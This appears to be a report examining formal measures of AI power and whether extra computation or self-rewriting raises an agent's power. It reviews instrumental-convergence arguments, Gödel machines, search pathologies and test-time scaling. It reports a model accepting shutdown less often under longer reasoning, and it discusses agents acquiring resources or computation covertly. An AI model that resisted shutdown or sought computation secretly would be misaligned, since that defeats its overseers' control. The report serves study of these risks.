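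Time can also pass while the agent thinks. Suppose each check takes the robot one time step, during which it stays on the porch and collects the porch's reward, and suppose γ is 0.99. A room that it reaches after $k$ checks then gives it only $0.99^k$ of the advantage it would have given immediately. The robot scores 0.526 if it refuses the offer and 0.540 if it accepts. The offer is still worth taking, but the gain has fallen from 0.163 to 0.014 because most of the extra checks come too late to matter. A faster processor raises the score much more. With all ten rooms and no limit on the number of checks, a robot that makes one check per step scores 0.541 and one that makes five scores 0.679. When thinking takes no time and only the number of checks is limited, the faster processor does not raise the score.

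## The view that the computer belongs in the model of the world

The pair $(s,b)$ adds the agent's budget to the model as a separate number. On the fourth view, the model shouldn't need that number, because a real computer is already part of the world. It sits in a room and draws electricity, and people can enlarge it, damage it or switch it off. An MDP leaves the computer out and treats the agent as something that chooses actions from outside the world. People who hold the fourth view accept scoring the best available plan, but they want the model to include the agent's processor and memory as resources that the agent can gain or lose by acting, just as it can gain or lose a room or a key.

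### A model of resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, cite Marvin Minsky's speculation that an AI system trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis might consume the Earth to build supercomputers that search for proofs faster. Their model is meant to formalize arguments of this kind.

The model's world is a set of regions, each in some state. At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each one. A region's share of the resources determines which actions the agent can take there, and actions can use up resources or produce new ones. The agent's utility is a sum of numbers, one for the final state of each region, and the agent follows whichever feasible strategy has the highest utility.

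Suppose that nothing that happens in one region affects the agent's utility, and that the agent can extract resources there without a lasting loss, as solar panels eventually produce as much energy as it took to make them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if these resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal strategy takes resources from the region. The result still holds if the agent cares a little about the region, as long as it gains more utility elsewhere than the region's state could affect.

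They illustrate this with a world made of bits. The agent can burn a bit for one unit of energy, which ruins the bit permanently, or spend one unit to flip a bit. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose there are two regions of four bits each, and the agent cares only about the second, which starts as four 0s. If it leaves the first region alone, it has to burn two bits in the second to flip the other two, and ends with two 1s. If it burns the whole first region, it can flip all four bits in the second, and ends with four 1s.

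This model does not account for Minsky's supercomputers. The agent follows the best strategy by definition, so it would value a data centre only for the energy released by burning it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that a modeller can add computation only crudely, for example by having the agent's actions take effect only every hundredth turn until it acquires certain resources. They call such solutions "somewhat ad hoc".

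In the example of the robot on the porch, a modeller could make "open the door" an action that requires a fast processor, and put a free processor in the garden. If the robot prefers some room to the porch, the theorem then implies that every optimal strategy picks up the processor. But this conclusion follows only because the modeller decided that the processor opens the door. To do this properly, the modeller would have to work out what an agent can achieve with each amount of computation. Benson-Tilsen and Soares leave that to future work, which they think could reveal incentives that only limited agents have, such as to acquire computing power or become more rational.

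### The best program for a machine

Twenty years earlier, Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, had made the machine part of the definition of a good agent. They distinguish an agent function, which gives an action for every possible history of observations, from the program that produces it. A given machine cannot produce most agent functions, whatever program it runs, because they require more calculation than it can finish before the next observation arrives.

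Their example is a chess program that searches every line of play to the end. It would choose the right move but could take $10^{50}$ times too long. In a tournament it would lose on time, so its actual behavior would be very different from perfect play.

They therefore choose the best program instead of the best actions. If $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs that machine $M$ can run, and $V(l,M,\mathbf{E})$ is the expected utility of running program $l$ on $M$ in a set of environments $\mathbf{E}$, a program is bounded-optimal if it is

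$$l_{\text{opt}} = \text{argmax}_{l\in\mathcal{L}_M} V(l,M,\mathbf{E}).$$

A computer with 8 megabytes of program memory can hold about $2^{67{,}000{,}000}$ different programs. At least one of them has the best expected result in tournament chess, though nobody knows which.

Russell and Subramanian can find the best program in simpler cases. In one example, a machine has three procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds, and the machine scores zero if it has no answer by then. Running only the 5-second procedure scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 on average, and no other sequence does better.

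On a machine twice as fast, the same program earns 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. The slowest procedure now takes 3.5 seconds and earns 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.455, the most any sequence can earn. The faster machine is therefore worth 0.205 to an agent that switches to the program that is now best, but only 0.125 to an agent that keeps its old one.

Averaging the value of the best program over many goals turns bounded optimality into a measure of power:

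$$\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{l\in\mathcal{L}_M} V_R(l,M,\mathbf{E})\right].$$

For the robot on the porch, $\mathbf{E}$ contains one building for each possible code. If there is no shortcut to finding the code, the best program can only test candidates. The scores then match those of budget-indexed power, and accepting the offer is the power-seeking action. This time the observer didn't have to choose an algorithm for the robot.

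### An agent that the world computes

Bounded optimality still puts the machine outside the world, where nothing can upgrade or break it. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, point out that an agent may take large risks if it doesn't recognise that something could alter its computer or memory. They put the agent into the world in two steps.

The first step moves the agent's program and memory into the environment. At each time step the agent proposes its next program, and the environment determines which program it actually gets. A separate machine with unlimited power still runs the program. The second step removes that machine, so that the environment itself carries out the agent's calculations. The value of an agent is then

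$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\left[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\right].$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the content of the agent's part of the world at step $t$, and $\pi_{<t}$ is its content at all earlier steps. The world's dynamics, $\rho$, give the probability of each next content. The utility function is $u$, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight of step $t$. The formula adds up utility as the world evolves. It has no separate term for the agent's actions, because the agent's choosing is itself a process in the world.

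Orseau and Ring maximize only once, at the start. They define the best agent as the initial program with the highest value among those up to a certain length, which they describe as the amount of code that programmers are ready to write. They need no time limit because the world determines how much computing gets done. After the first step, the program may grow, and it may also improve the device that runs it. If it builds itself a faster computer, it gets credit for whatever it achieves with that computer.

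One example is a grid of cells like John Conway's Game of Life, where each cell changes according to its neighbours. The agent is a patch of cells, and it earns 1 for every step in which a certain pattern, its "heart", survives. Patterns that move in from outside the patch can destroy the heart, so a good initial program has to avoid them.

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, use worlds of the same kind to argue against limits that a modeller imposes by hand, which they consider ad hoc and hard to measure outside simple cases. If the agent is a finite patch in an infinite grid, the size of the patch already limits what it can remember and compute. Taking over more cells then gives the agent more memory, just as taking over a room gives it more space. They also define interactivity, a measure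 of an agent's ability to keep adapting its behaviour by learning new predictions. The agent's capacity limits its interactivity, but interactivity isn't defined over a range of goals, so it doesn't measure power in Turner and colleagues' sense.

### What a maximum over programs leaves out

The following argument is original to this report. A best-program score depends on the machine, the environments and the goals, but not on the program the machine is running now. A faster processor or a larger memory can raise the score by changing what the best program can do, but better software for the same machine can't, because the better program was already one of the options. A best-program measure therefore assigns no value to self-improvement because it assumes the best program, just as POWER assigns no value to computation because it assumes the best policy.

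Suppose the robot's door does have a shortcut, the one-step formula for the code, which fits in the robot's memory. The best program uses the formula, so the robot scores 11/12, or 0.917, with 100 checks. Discovering the formula doesn't change this score, just as it didn't change POWER.

The shortcut also makes the extra checks worthless, so refusing the offer is again the power-seeking action, even though a robot that doesn't know the formula would gain by accepting. Whether the measure assigns value to computation therefore depends on whether a shortcut exists, and for many problems nobody knows whether one does.

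Orseau and Ring think it reasonable to read bounded optimality as covering programs that rewrite themselves. Russell and Subramanian expect that a learning agent with too little room for one program that keeps working will have to rewrite its code as it becomes obsolete. A machine that lets programs edit their own code can therefore score higher than one that doesn't, and an agent could gain power by getting permission to edit itself. Using that permission well wouldn't add any more, because the agent's measured power already includes the benefit.

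Orseau and Ring's version has the same gap, since it also takes a maximum over initial programs. Without the maximum, an observer could score the agent's present program by following the world forward and averaging the result over many utility functions. But every program that didn't take its goal as an input would then get the same score, like the trained Atari network, because the world would unfold in the same way whichever function the observer used.

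Russell and Subramanian also define a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality, which can express the value of better software as an equivalent gain in hardware. A program meets the average-case version if, on a machine $k$ times faster (or with $k$ times more memory), it does at least as well as any program on the original machine. They say such a program is "basically along the right lines". The robot that has 100 checks and tests candidates one by one would need a machine ten times faster to match the robot with the formula, so learning the formula is worth as much to it as a tenfold speedup. An observer has to compare two particular programs to find this value.

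### A machine that starts with a poor program

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes an agent that can gain from better software because it starts from a particular program that is usually far from optimal. One part of the program interacts with the world, and the other searches for proofs. The proof searcher works from axioms that describe the hardware, the cost of each instruction, whatever the designers know about the environment, the initial program itself, and the utility function. It looks for a replacement program and a proof that switching to it now has a higher expected utility than carrying on. When it finds both, it makes the switch, which can overwrite any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

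Typically, utility is the expected total reward from the present step to the end of the machine's life, so time spent on proofs counts because it uses up part of that life. The machine could also keep its current program and continue searching for other replacements, so the proof has to show that switching now is better than waiting for a better one. Schmidhuber's main theorem, which follows almost directly, is that if the axioms are consistent, any switch the machine makes is at least as good as anything it could expect from continuing its search. This doesn't make the new program bounded-optimal, because a much better one may exist that the machine would take too long to find.

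Suppose the robot on the porch uses 40 of its 100 checks' worth of computation to look for a proof that the formula works. If it finds one, its expected result is 0.917. If it doesn't, it has 60 checks left and its expected result is 0.525, compared with 0.542 if it hadn't searched. The search is worthwhile if the chance of success is above about 4%.

An observer could score a Gödel machine by averaging its results over many goals, changing only the utility function in its axioms each time. The score would belong to a particular program, so a good rewrite could raise it. Faster hardware could raise it too. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a machine with a life of 100 years finds a proof that it should spend ten of them building faster hardware. If it gains no utility while it builds and afterwards gains utility in proportion to its speed, this increases its total utility as long as the new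 hardware is more than 11% faster. With only 15 years left, the new hardware would have to be more than three times as fast.

The machine has to ignore any improvement whose value it can't prove within its limits of time and memory. Some proofs may be simple, such as showing that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the time it takes, without calculating the utility of making or not making the change. But Schmidhuber also notes that one can construct environments in which the machine never proves that any rewrite is useful, so it always keeps its first program.

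*Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) calls the proof requirement impractical and replaces it with experiments. Its system modifies the code of AI agents that write software and tests whether the new versions perform better. *Hyperagents* (2026) points out that people wrote the part of that system that generates instructions for self-improvement, and that the system can't change it. The paper compares this design with agents that can also modify how they make improvements. Anyone who records an agent's software as part of its state has to include the improvement procedure, because two agents that are equally good at their tasks today may improve at different rates.

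### The burden of modelling one's own hardware

All of this requires a description of the computer. Schmidhuber gives a sample axiom for a 64-bit chip, which states that the number marking the current instruction goes up by one at each step unless there is a jump. A full description would need axioms for everything else the chip does. The machine also has to observe itself while running, and some parts of its memory change as it reads them. Schmidhuber adds a check that prevents it from using such readings. Real hardware also makes errors, and he suggests that a realistic version should attach probabilities to its theorems.

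Including the exact contents of an 8-megabyte memory in an MDP also multiplies the number of states by about $10^{20{,}000{,}000}$, so averaging over goals in such a model is possible only in principle. The pair $(s,b)$ adds just one number to each state.

Reasoning about one's successors creates a logical problem too. *New paper* (2014), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarises a reply to Orseau and Ring by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares. They show that an agent that treats its future versions as an ordinary part of the world can reason badly in two ways. It may put off an important task forever because each version expects the next to do it, or it may reject rewrites that are obviously safe. An agent that acts only on proofs would look for a proof that whatever its successor proves is true, but Löb's theorem implies that a consistent formal system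 can't prove this in general about itself. The Gödel machine has to prove claims about programs that may go on rewriting themselves by proof, so the second problem could stop it from making some good rewrites.

Orseau and Ring avoid the problem by calculating each program's value from outside. The best program then handles self-reference only as well as is worthwhile. This works as a definition, but the calculation needs the dynamics $\rho$ of the world that contains the agent, and they say we "greatly lack insight" into $\rho$.

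Later work hasn't settled how an agent should learn about a world that includes itself. AIXI is an idealised agent that weighs all computable hypotheses about its environment and acts on the world from outside. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study a variant that predicts its own actions by the same rules as its observations. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reports that this variant fails to learn some sequences chosen by an adversary, and proposes a different class of models to fix this.

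### Where the agent ends

Even with a perfect description of the hardware, someone has to decide which part of the world is the agent. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that nearly every agent has many plausible boundaries. They cite Nan Jiang's example of a learning algorithm that uses a neural network to process its observations. The boundary could go around the whole network or only its last few layers. Jiang proved that the optimal policy can change with the boundary.

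A best-program measure is especially sensitive to the choice of boundary, because it assumes the best possible software inside the boundary and the actual software outside it. Suppose the robot consists of a planner, which tests candidate codes one by one, and a small controller, which can only run the planner or leave it off. If the boundary surrounds both, and the formula exists and fits in memory, the robot scores 0.917 whether or not it has discovered the formula. If the boundary surrounds only the controller, the planner is part of the world. The best the controller can do is run the planner, and the robot scores 0.542. Installing the formula in the planner then raises the score to 0.917.

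The second boundary gives value to self-improvement in the planner, but an upgrade to the controller still adds nothing. Moving the boundary further in, until nothing is left inside, would give value to every piece of software but leave no choices to maximize over. The modeller therefore has to leave something inside, and the measure treats that part as perfect.

The boundary may also move from where the modeller put it. Orseau and Ring say that it may quickly blur or disappear once the agent starts to interact with its world. In the grid of cells, the agent and its heart may drift away from the patch where they began. An observer who kept scoring the original patch would then be measuring the power of whatever now occupied it.

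## Whether more computation always gives more power

Formal measures of power differ on what happens to an agent's score when its computer gets faster. Its POWER stays the same. A best-program score stays the same or rises, as long as the faster machine can still run everything the old one could. A score based on the plans that the agent's own policy-finder returns can rise, stay the same or fall, so under this measure a faster computer can reduce the agent's power.

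### The case for "always"

An agent with a budget of 500 checks can make 100 of them and ignore the rest, so it can still do everything it could do with 100. Economists call this assumption free disposal, because throwing away a surplus costs nothing. If $\mathcal{L}_b$ is the set of programs that run within budget $b$, and $b'$ is a larger budget, then $\mathcal{L}_{b'}$ contains all of $\mathcal{L}_b$, so

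$$\max_{l\in\mathcal{L}_{b'}} V(l) \;\geq\; \max_{l\in\mathcal{L}_b} V(l).$$

An agent that isn't running the best program has to decide how much of its computation budget to use. If it decides perfectly, it stops when more thinking isn't worth it, so a larger budget never lowers its expected result.

This claim is about averages. Suppose an agent gives plan A a 60% chance of being better than plan B, and can run a calculation that picks the better plan 80% of the time. If the calculation picks B, B's chance of being better rises to 73%, so the agent should switch to B. The agent ends up with the better plan 80% of the time instead of 60%, but in 12% of cases it switches from the better plan to the worse one.

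The argument relies on four assumptions: unused capacity has no downside, the world doesn't change while the agent thinks, the agent has a sound rule for when to stop, and nobody else behaves differently because of what the agent could compute. The first can fail for physical reasons. For example, a large processor can drain a robot's battery even while idle.

Suppose extra computation lowers an agent's result, but adding an instruction to stop at the old budget would undo the loss. If that instruction uses no computation itself, the loss comes from the agent's procedure.

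### Deciding takes time

Russell and Subramanian's machine with the unknown deadline shows both kinds of loss. Its five-second procedure scores 0.25 on average, while its seven-second procedure scores only 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, because the deadline more often falls before it finishes. A machine that always ran its longest procedure would therefore do worse after acquiring the seven-second one, unless it was also instructed to ignore the new procedure.

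Suppose instead that the machine chooses correctly between the two, but takes a second to choose. The five-second answer then arrives after six seconds and earns 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, while the seven-second answer earns 0.14. The machine did better when it had only one procedure, because it spent no time choosing.

Choosing how long to spend on that decision would take time too, and Ortega and colleagues wanted to avoid this endless regress. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) proposes fast approximate rules for handling it. Nothing is lost if a designer who knows the deadlines in advance builds the right choice into the machine. But an agent facing unfamiliar problems has no such designer, so it would still lose something however good its procedure was.

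### Deeper search, worse moves

Most game programs can't search to the end of a game. They look a fixed number of moves ahead, estimate how good each resulting position is, and work backwards, assuming each player will choose their best move. This method is called minimax. Programmers long assumed that looking further ahead gives better moves.

Nau (1980), in *Pathology on Game Trees*, proved that for an infinite class of games, searching deeper makes a program less likely to choose a correct move. As the search deepens without reaching the end of the game, the chance of a correct move approaches that of choosing at random. Deeper search makes it increasingly likely that every available move gets the same value, so the program has no basis for choosing among them. The proof assumes that errors in the program's estimates of positions are independent.

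In *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, Nau (1982) found the effect in a game that Judea Pearl had invented for another purpose. Each square of a board holds a random 0 or 1. The players take turns cutting the board in half and discarding one half, one player cutting vertically and the other horizontally, until one square is left. The player who moved last wins if that square holds a 1. The program evaluates a position by counting its 1s.

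Nau then changed how the board is filled. His "incremental" game has the same rules and estimate, but each move raises or lowers the position's strength by one point, and the final strength determines the last square. Strong positions therefore tend to lead to other strong positions. The figures below give the chance of choosing correctly with 14 moves left, when one of the two available moves wins and the other loses.

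| Moves searched | Pearl's game | Incremental game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.601 | 0.877 |
| 6 | 0.570 | 0.946 |
| 12 | 0.501 | 0.981 |
| 13 | 1 | 1 |

In Pearl's game, a program that searches 12 moves ahead evaluates 2,048 times as many positions as one that searches one move ahead. Yet it plays hardly better than chance, even though its evaluations become much more accurate near the end of the game. Nau suggested that chess and checkers avoid this problem partly because their positions change gradually.

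Instructing the program to search only one move ahead would restore the 0.601, so the fault is in the procedure. A modeller could allow for this by defining budget-indexed power as the agent's score at the best budget up to $b$. In Pearl's game, the score would then never fall, and it would stay at 0.601 until the search reached 13 moves. But this definition assumes that the program can work out when to stop searching, and minimax includes no method for doing so.

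The evaluation function also affects whether deeper search helps. Abramson (2013), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, ran the same program with two evaluation functions. Minimax got worse with depth when the function detected wins only at the end of the game, but not when it detected them at various earlier points.

The effect also occurs outside invented games. Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, found that looking further ahead sometimes led to worse decisions in two chess endgames, a modified version of kalah and the 8-puzzle. *Thinking Too Much* reports that the effect is "quite common" when a program finds paths across maps from commercial computer games, a task with no opponent.

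Newer search methods can have the same problem. Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaGo used, grows its search tree one position at a time and judges each move by the average result of the positions examined beyond it. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, tested the method on artificial games, 500 for each setting. They varied the chance that an inferior move in a winning position throws the win away. When that chance was 1, more search eventually made the program's decisions worse, whatever the other settings were. A program that chose well after examining 100 positions could choose worse after 10,000. When the chance was 0.5, the effect almost vanished.

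They also proved that this can happen when the program judges every position it reaches perfectly. If the program spreads its search evenly enough, the share of winning positions deep in the tree becomes nearly the same after a good move as after a bad one, and averaging hides the difference. The method does find the best move with unlimited search, so the harm occurs at intermediate amounts of search. About 40–50% of the chess positions they sampled were unforgiving, with a measured rate above 0.9, but they left open whether the method gets worse with more search in real games.

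### Longer plans with a poor model

A planner with plenty of computation can also do badly because its model of the world is wrong. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, studied agents that plan with a model estimated from data. An agent can shorten its planning horizon by calculating with a lower discount factor than the one in its goal, which saves computation. The shorter horizon gives worse plans if the model is exact, but it can give better ones if the model is estimated.

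When an agent plans further ahead, more policies could turn out to be optimal, so there are more ways for an error in its model to make a bad policy look best. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that the bound Jiang and colleagues proved depends on the number of policies that could be optimal at the chosen horizon and on how many times the agent has sampled each transition. Intermediate discount factors did best in experiments, and the best value rose as the model improved. *POMRL* (2022) likewise found that the best horizon lengthens with more data.

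The robot in the earlier example can go left to a room worth 29.7 or right towards a vault worth 90.4. Suppose there are now 100 one-way corridors on the right, and one corridor in 1,000 ends in a vault. The robot's model shows every real vault, but also shows a vault in 5% of the corridors that have none.

A robot that looks five steps ahead sees no vaults and takes the room. One that looks 14 steps ahead almost certainly sees at least one vault and goes for it. But a vault in the model has only a 2% chance of being real, so the trip is worth about 1.8. Including the rare cases in which the model shows no vaults, the robot that looks 14 steps ahead averages about 1.9, while the other gets 29.7. With this planner, budget-indexed power would be much lower with the extra lookahead.

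The loss comes from treating the model as exact. A robot that knew how often its model was wrong would calculate the 2% and go left, however far ahead it could see. A better procedure can therefore remove the loss, but it requires the error rate, and in a large world it may also need far more computation to weigh all the ways the model could be wrong. Shortening the horizon instead takes less computation, but it still requires at least a rough idea of the model's accuracy.

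More accurate predictions don't guarantee better plans. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three versions of a learned world model using the same planner on identical episodes. The version with the smallest one-step prediction error was the worst of the three at long-horizon planning under both budgets tested. One possible reason is that the more accurate model led the planner to commit to extreme actions. But the versions also differed in how much context they used, so comparing only three isn't enough to show that accuracy was responsible.

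### Language models that reason for longer

Many language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and developers can give them more computation by letting the chain grow. Longer chains usually improve the answers, but Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks where they make the answers worse.

Their simplest task tells the model that it has, say, an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statements about probability, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer to all 2,500 questions is two. Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of them right with little or no reasoning, but only about 85–90% when it reasoned at length. With snippets of Python code as the distraction, its accuracy fell to about 80%. In their reasoning, the models considered the simple answer and then returned to the distractions. OpenAI's o3 was more stable on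 the probability version, and it improved on the Python version when the researchers asked for more reasoning.

The researchers varied the length of reasoning either by asking for a larger reasoning budget or by taking five answers to the same question and comparing the shorter ones with the longer ones. The second method produced the largest fall, from 70% to 30% for DeepSeek R1 with five distractions, but it gives weaker evidence because a model that is already confused may write more. R1 did not show this fall when the researchers set the budget, whereas Claude Opus 4 got worse under both methods.

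In another task, models predict a student's grade from facts about the student's life. Study hours are the best predictor of the real grades. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, which are weaker predictors. Giving the models examples of other students with their grades largely corrected this. Gema and colleagues found no decline with longer reasoning on standard arithmetic benchmarks.

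These losses look like faults of the procedure, since a short answer was available and often right, and training can reduce them. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes models that answer questions about sound and that did worse, or no better, when they reasoned for longer. After training that rewarded the quality of the reasoning as well as the final answer, accuracy rose with length to a peak of 76.5%. Adding a penalty for overthinking raised the peak to 77.1%, at a length of only 35–40 tokens, or a few dozen words.

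Gema and colleagues also found that the preferences a model expresses can change as it reasons for longer, which a power score would not measure. They asked models, for example, how they felt about being unplugged and replaced by a better assistant. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, the share of its answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47%. For o3 the share rose slightly, from 72% to 76%. Sonnet 4 often questioned whether the preference it was expressing was real, and answers to a questionnaire aren't the same as goals. Still, budget-indexed power holds the goal fixed while the budget changes, and these answers give some reason to doubt that a model's goals are always independent of its budget.

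### Agents that rewrite themselves

An optimal agent loses nothing by being able to rewrite its own software, if it judges rewrites by its present goal and foresees their effects. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens if the agent falls slightly short of optimal in one of four ways. It may choose slightly worse actions than the best available, have a slightly wrong goal, have slightly wrong beliefs about the world, or discount the future too heavily.

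Only the first can grow worse over time through self-modification. Suppose an agent's choices at the outset cost it at most ε of its total discounted reward. Then the reward it loses from step $t$ onwards, counted without the discounting of the earlier steps, can be as large as

$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right),$$

where the second term is the most the agent could ever earn. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, that maximum is 100. An error of 0.001 of each kind then gives these limits on the loss:

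| Imperfection | At step 1 | At step 1,000 | At step 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly worse choices | 0.001 | 23 | 100 |
| Slightly wrong goal | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Slightly wrong beliefs | 18 | 18 | 18 |

The 0.001 is an error in the total for the first row, in the reward at each step for the second, and in probabilities for the third. The loss from discounting too heavily depends on the gap between the two discount factors, and self-modification doesn't increase that loss either.

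The values in the first row grow because the agent gives the distant future almost no weight. It could install a policy that works perfectly for about 1,150 steps and earns nothing afterwards. Measured from the start, the later failure lowers the policy's value by only 0.001, which is within the agent's margin of error. Agents with the other three imperfections choose perfectly by their own standards, so they never install a policy they expect to do worse.

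The rewrite's effect on measured power depends on when the observer measures it. The rewrite barely lowers a score taken from the starting state with the agent's own discount factor, but it can reduce a score taken 1,150 steps later to zero.

A ban on rewriting itself would prevent the loss, but the agent's own calculations give it little reason to adopt one. Every real agent makes some errors when choosing, so any limited agent that can freely rewrite itself would still face this risk, though a higher γ slows the decline. Tětek and colleagues stress that these are worst cases. They assume that the agent has unlimited freedom to rewrite itself and that nobody can step in to correct it, and they don't imply that a typical agent would deteriorate like this.

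### When others can see the gain

Extra computation can also hurt an agent that uses it without mistakes, if other people respond to it. Suppose the owner of the locked building would lose 20 if the robot found the code, and could spend 5 on a new lock with 10,000 possible codes.

With 100 checks, the robot has a 10% chance of finding the old lock's code, so the owner expects to lose 2. A new lock would cut the expected loss to 0.2, but it costs 5, so the owner keeps the old one. If the robot has 500 checks, the owner would expect to lose 10 with the old lock. The new lock would cut that to 1, or 6 including the price, so the owner replaces the lock.

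The robot then has a 5% chance of getting in instead of 10%. Its expected result falls from 0.542 to 0.521, although it has five times as many checks. If the owner hadn't known about the extra checks, the expected result would have risen to 0.708.

Instructing the robot to stop after 100 checks doesn't help here, because the owner responds to what the robot could do. If the robot announced that it would use only 100 checks, the owner would have no reason to believe it. The robot would have to get rid of the extra capacity in a way that the owner could see and the robot couldn't reverse.

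Budget-indexed power gives the right answer in this case only if the world model includes the owner's response. If the modeller holds the lock fixed, acquiring the checks looks like a large gain. If the owner installs the new lock in response to the move to 500 checks, the move counts as a loss, and the power-seeking action is to turn the checks down or acquire them in secret.

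## Whether a use for computation implies a drive to acquire it

If a faster computer would raise an agent's budget-indexed power, it would help the agent with many of its possible goals. The usual argument about AI has the stronger conclusion that a capable system will acquire the computer and rewrite its own software. Whether that follows depends on what the agent wants and what it would have to give up.

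### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's exceptions

The best-known early version of the argument is *The Basic AI Drives*, by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008). In a talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he gave the example of a robot that only wants to play chess. Unlike an ordinary move, which affects one game, a better search algorithm affects every game the robot will ever play. Omohundro concluded that almost any sufficiently powerful system, whatever its goal, would have a strong motive to improve itself.

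His later paper *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) makes the same point about efficiency. A system has to find and install an improvement only once and benefits from it for as long as it runs, so it does best to make the improvement early. For example, a rewrite that takes ten hours and shortens all later work by a tenth saves time overall if the system has more than 100 hours of work left.

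Omohundro expected self-modifying systems to study themselves closely before changing anything, because a change that slightly altered the chess robot's goal would make its whole future worse by its present standards. He also thought it hopeless to forbid self-modification. A robot without access to its machine code could write a new layer of software on top of the old one, or build another machine to do the forbidden calculation.

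Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He points out that people have good instrumental reasons to file their tax returns, but nobody has a drive to do it. He also allows more exceptions than Omohundro does, for instance in the case of inconsistent beliefs. A bookmaker can offer an agent with inconsistent beliefs a series of bets that each look good to the agent but together guarantee a loss. Omohundro expects a self-improving system to remove every such weakness if doing so takes few enough resources. Bostrom replies that an agent that never bets, or never expects to meet such a bookmaker, has little to gain from making its beliefs consistent and may save effort by leaving them alone.

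Other exceptions come from the agent's goals or from other agents. Some goals include not knowing certain things. An agent may stay ignorant to make a commitment believable. For example, the robot on the porch might do better if the building's owner saw it give up extra checks. Even an agent with no rivals could decline to develop a technology that it has no use for, that would take too much effort, or that might make the agent unstable.

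But Bostrom also thinks that very modest goals could lead an agent to acquire resources without limit. His example is an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check that there really are 32, and then to check again. Each check is worth less than the one before, but if checking uses up nothing the agent values, it has no reason to stop.

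### What the optimal-policy theorems support

Turner and colleagues' theorems make part of this argument precise by showing that, for most shuffles of a reward function, an optimal agent keeps its options open and avoids shutdown. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. The philosopher David Thorstad notes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that they give no extended argument for this conjecture.

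Even if the conjecture is true, it doesn't cover better software or extra computation for thinking, since an optimal agent has no use for either.

Omohundro imagines a system that starts out flawed and improves until it behaves like the perfectly rational agent of economic theory. The theorems describe only an agent that is already perfectly rational, so they do not cover the process of improvement that interests him.

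### Counting the goals that favour the purchase

The following count is original to this report. It compares the robot on the porch with an optimal robot when both receive the earlier offer of 400 extra checks for the attic. An observer who knows only that the eleven rewards differ should treat each of the eleven places as equally likely to be the robot's favourite.

| The robot's favourite place | Share of goals | Buying, for an optimal robot | Buying, for the robot with 100 checks |
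|---|---|---|---|
| The porch | 1/11 | No difference | No difference |
| One of the nine rooms it would keep | 9/11 | No difference | Better |
| The attic | 1/11 | Worse | Depends on the other rewards |

The optimal robot can already get in, so the extra checks never help it, and they hurt it if its goal is the attic. The limited robot still gains by buying under at least nine goals in eleven.

A robot that likes the attic best has a 10% chance of reaching it without buying, or a 50% chance of reaching the best other room if it buys. It should buy if that room's reward exceeds the porch's by more than a fifth of the amount by which the attic's does. When the rewards are independent uniform draws, this holds for seven-eighths of the goals that put the attic first. Across all goals, buying benefits the limited robot in about 90% of cases, makes no difference in 9% and leaves it worse off in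 about 1%.

So the limited robot has a reason to acquire computation under most goals, while the optimal robot has no such reason under any goal. However, a purchase can be better under most goals and still lower budget-indexed power, which is an average. If the seller offers only one extra check for the attic, the average result falls from 0.5417 to 0.5413, yet the purchase is better under at least nine goals in eleven, by a tiny margin in each.

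Suppose the seller offers 400 checks in exchange for nine of the ten rooms. The average rises from 0.542 to 0.583, because a robot that likes the remaining room gains a great deal and robots with other goals lose little. But the robot would refuse under 49% of goals and accept under only 42%. To predict whether an agent with an unknown goal will buy computation, an observer needs to know the share of goals that favor buying it, because the average measures how much power the agent would gain.

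### When the purchase is worthwhile

The size of the gain depends on how hard the problem is. The table gives the robot's average result on the original offer for different numbers of candidate codes.

| Candidate codes | Refuse (100 checks, ten rooms) | Accept (500 checks, nine rooms) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.917 | 0.909 | −0.008 |
| 500 | 0.583 | 0.909 | 0.326 |
| 1,000 | 0.542 | 0.705 | 0.163 |
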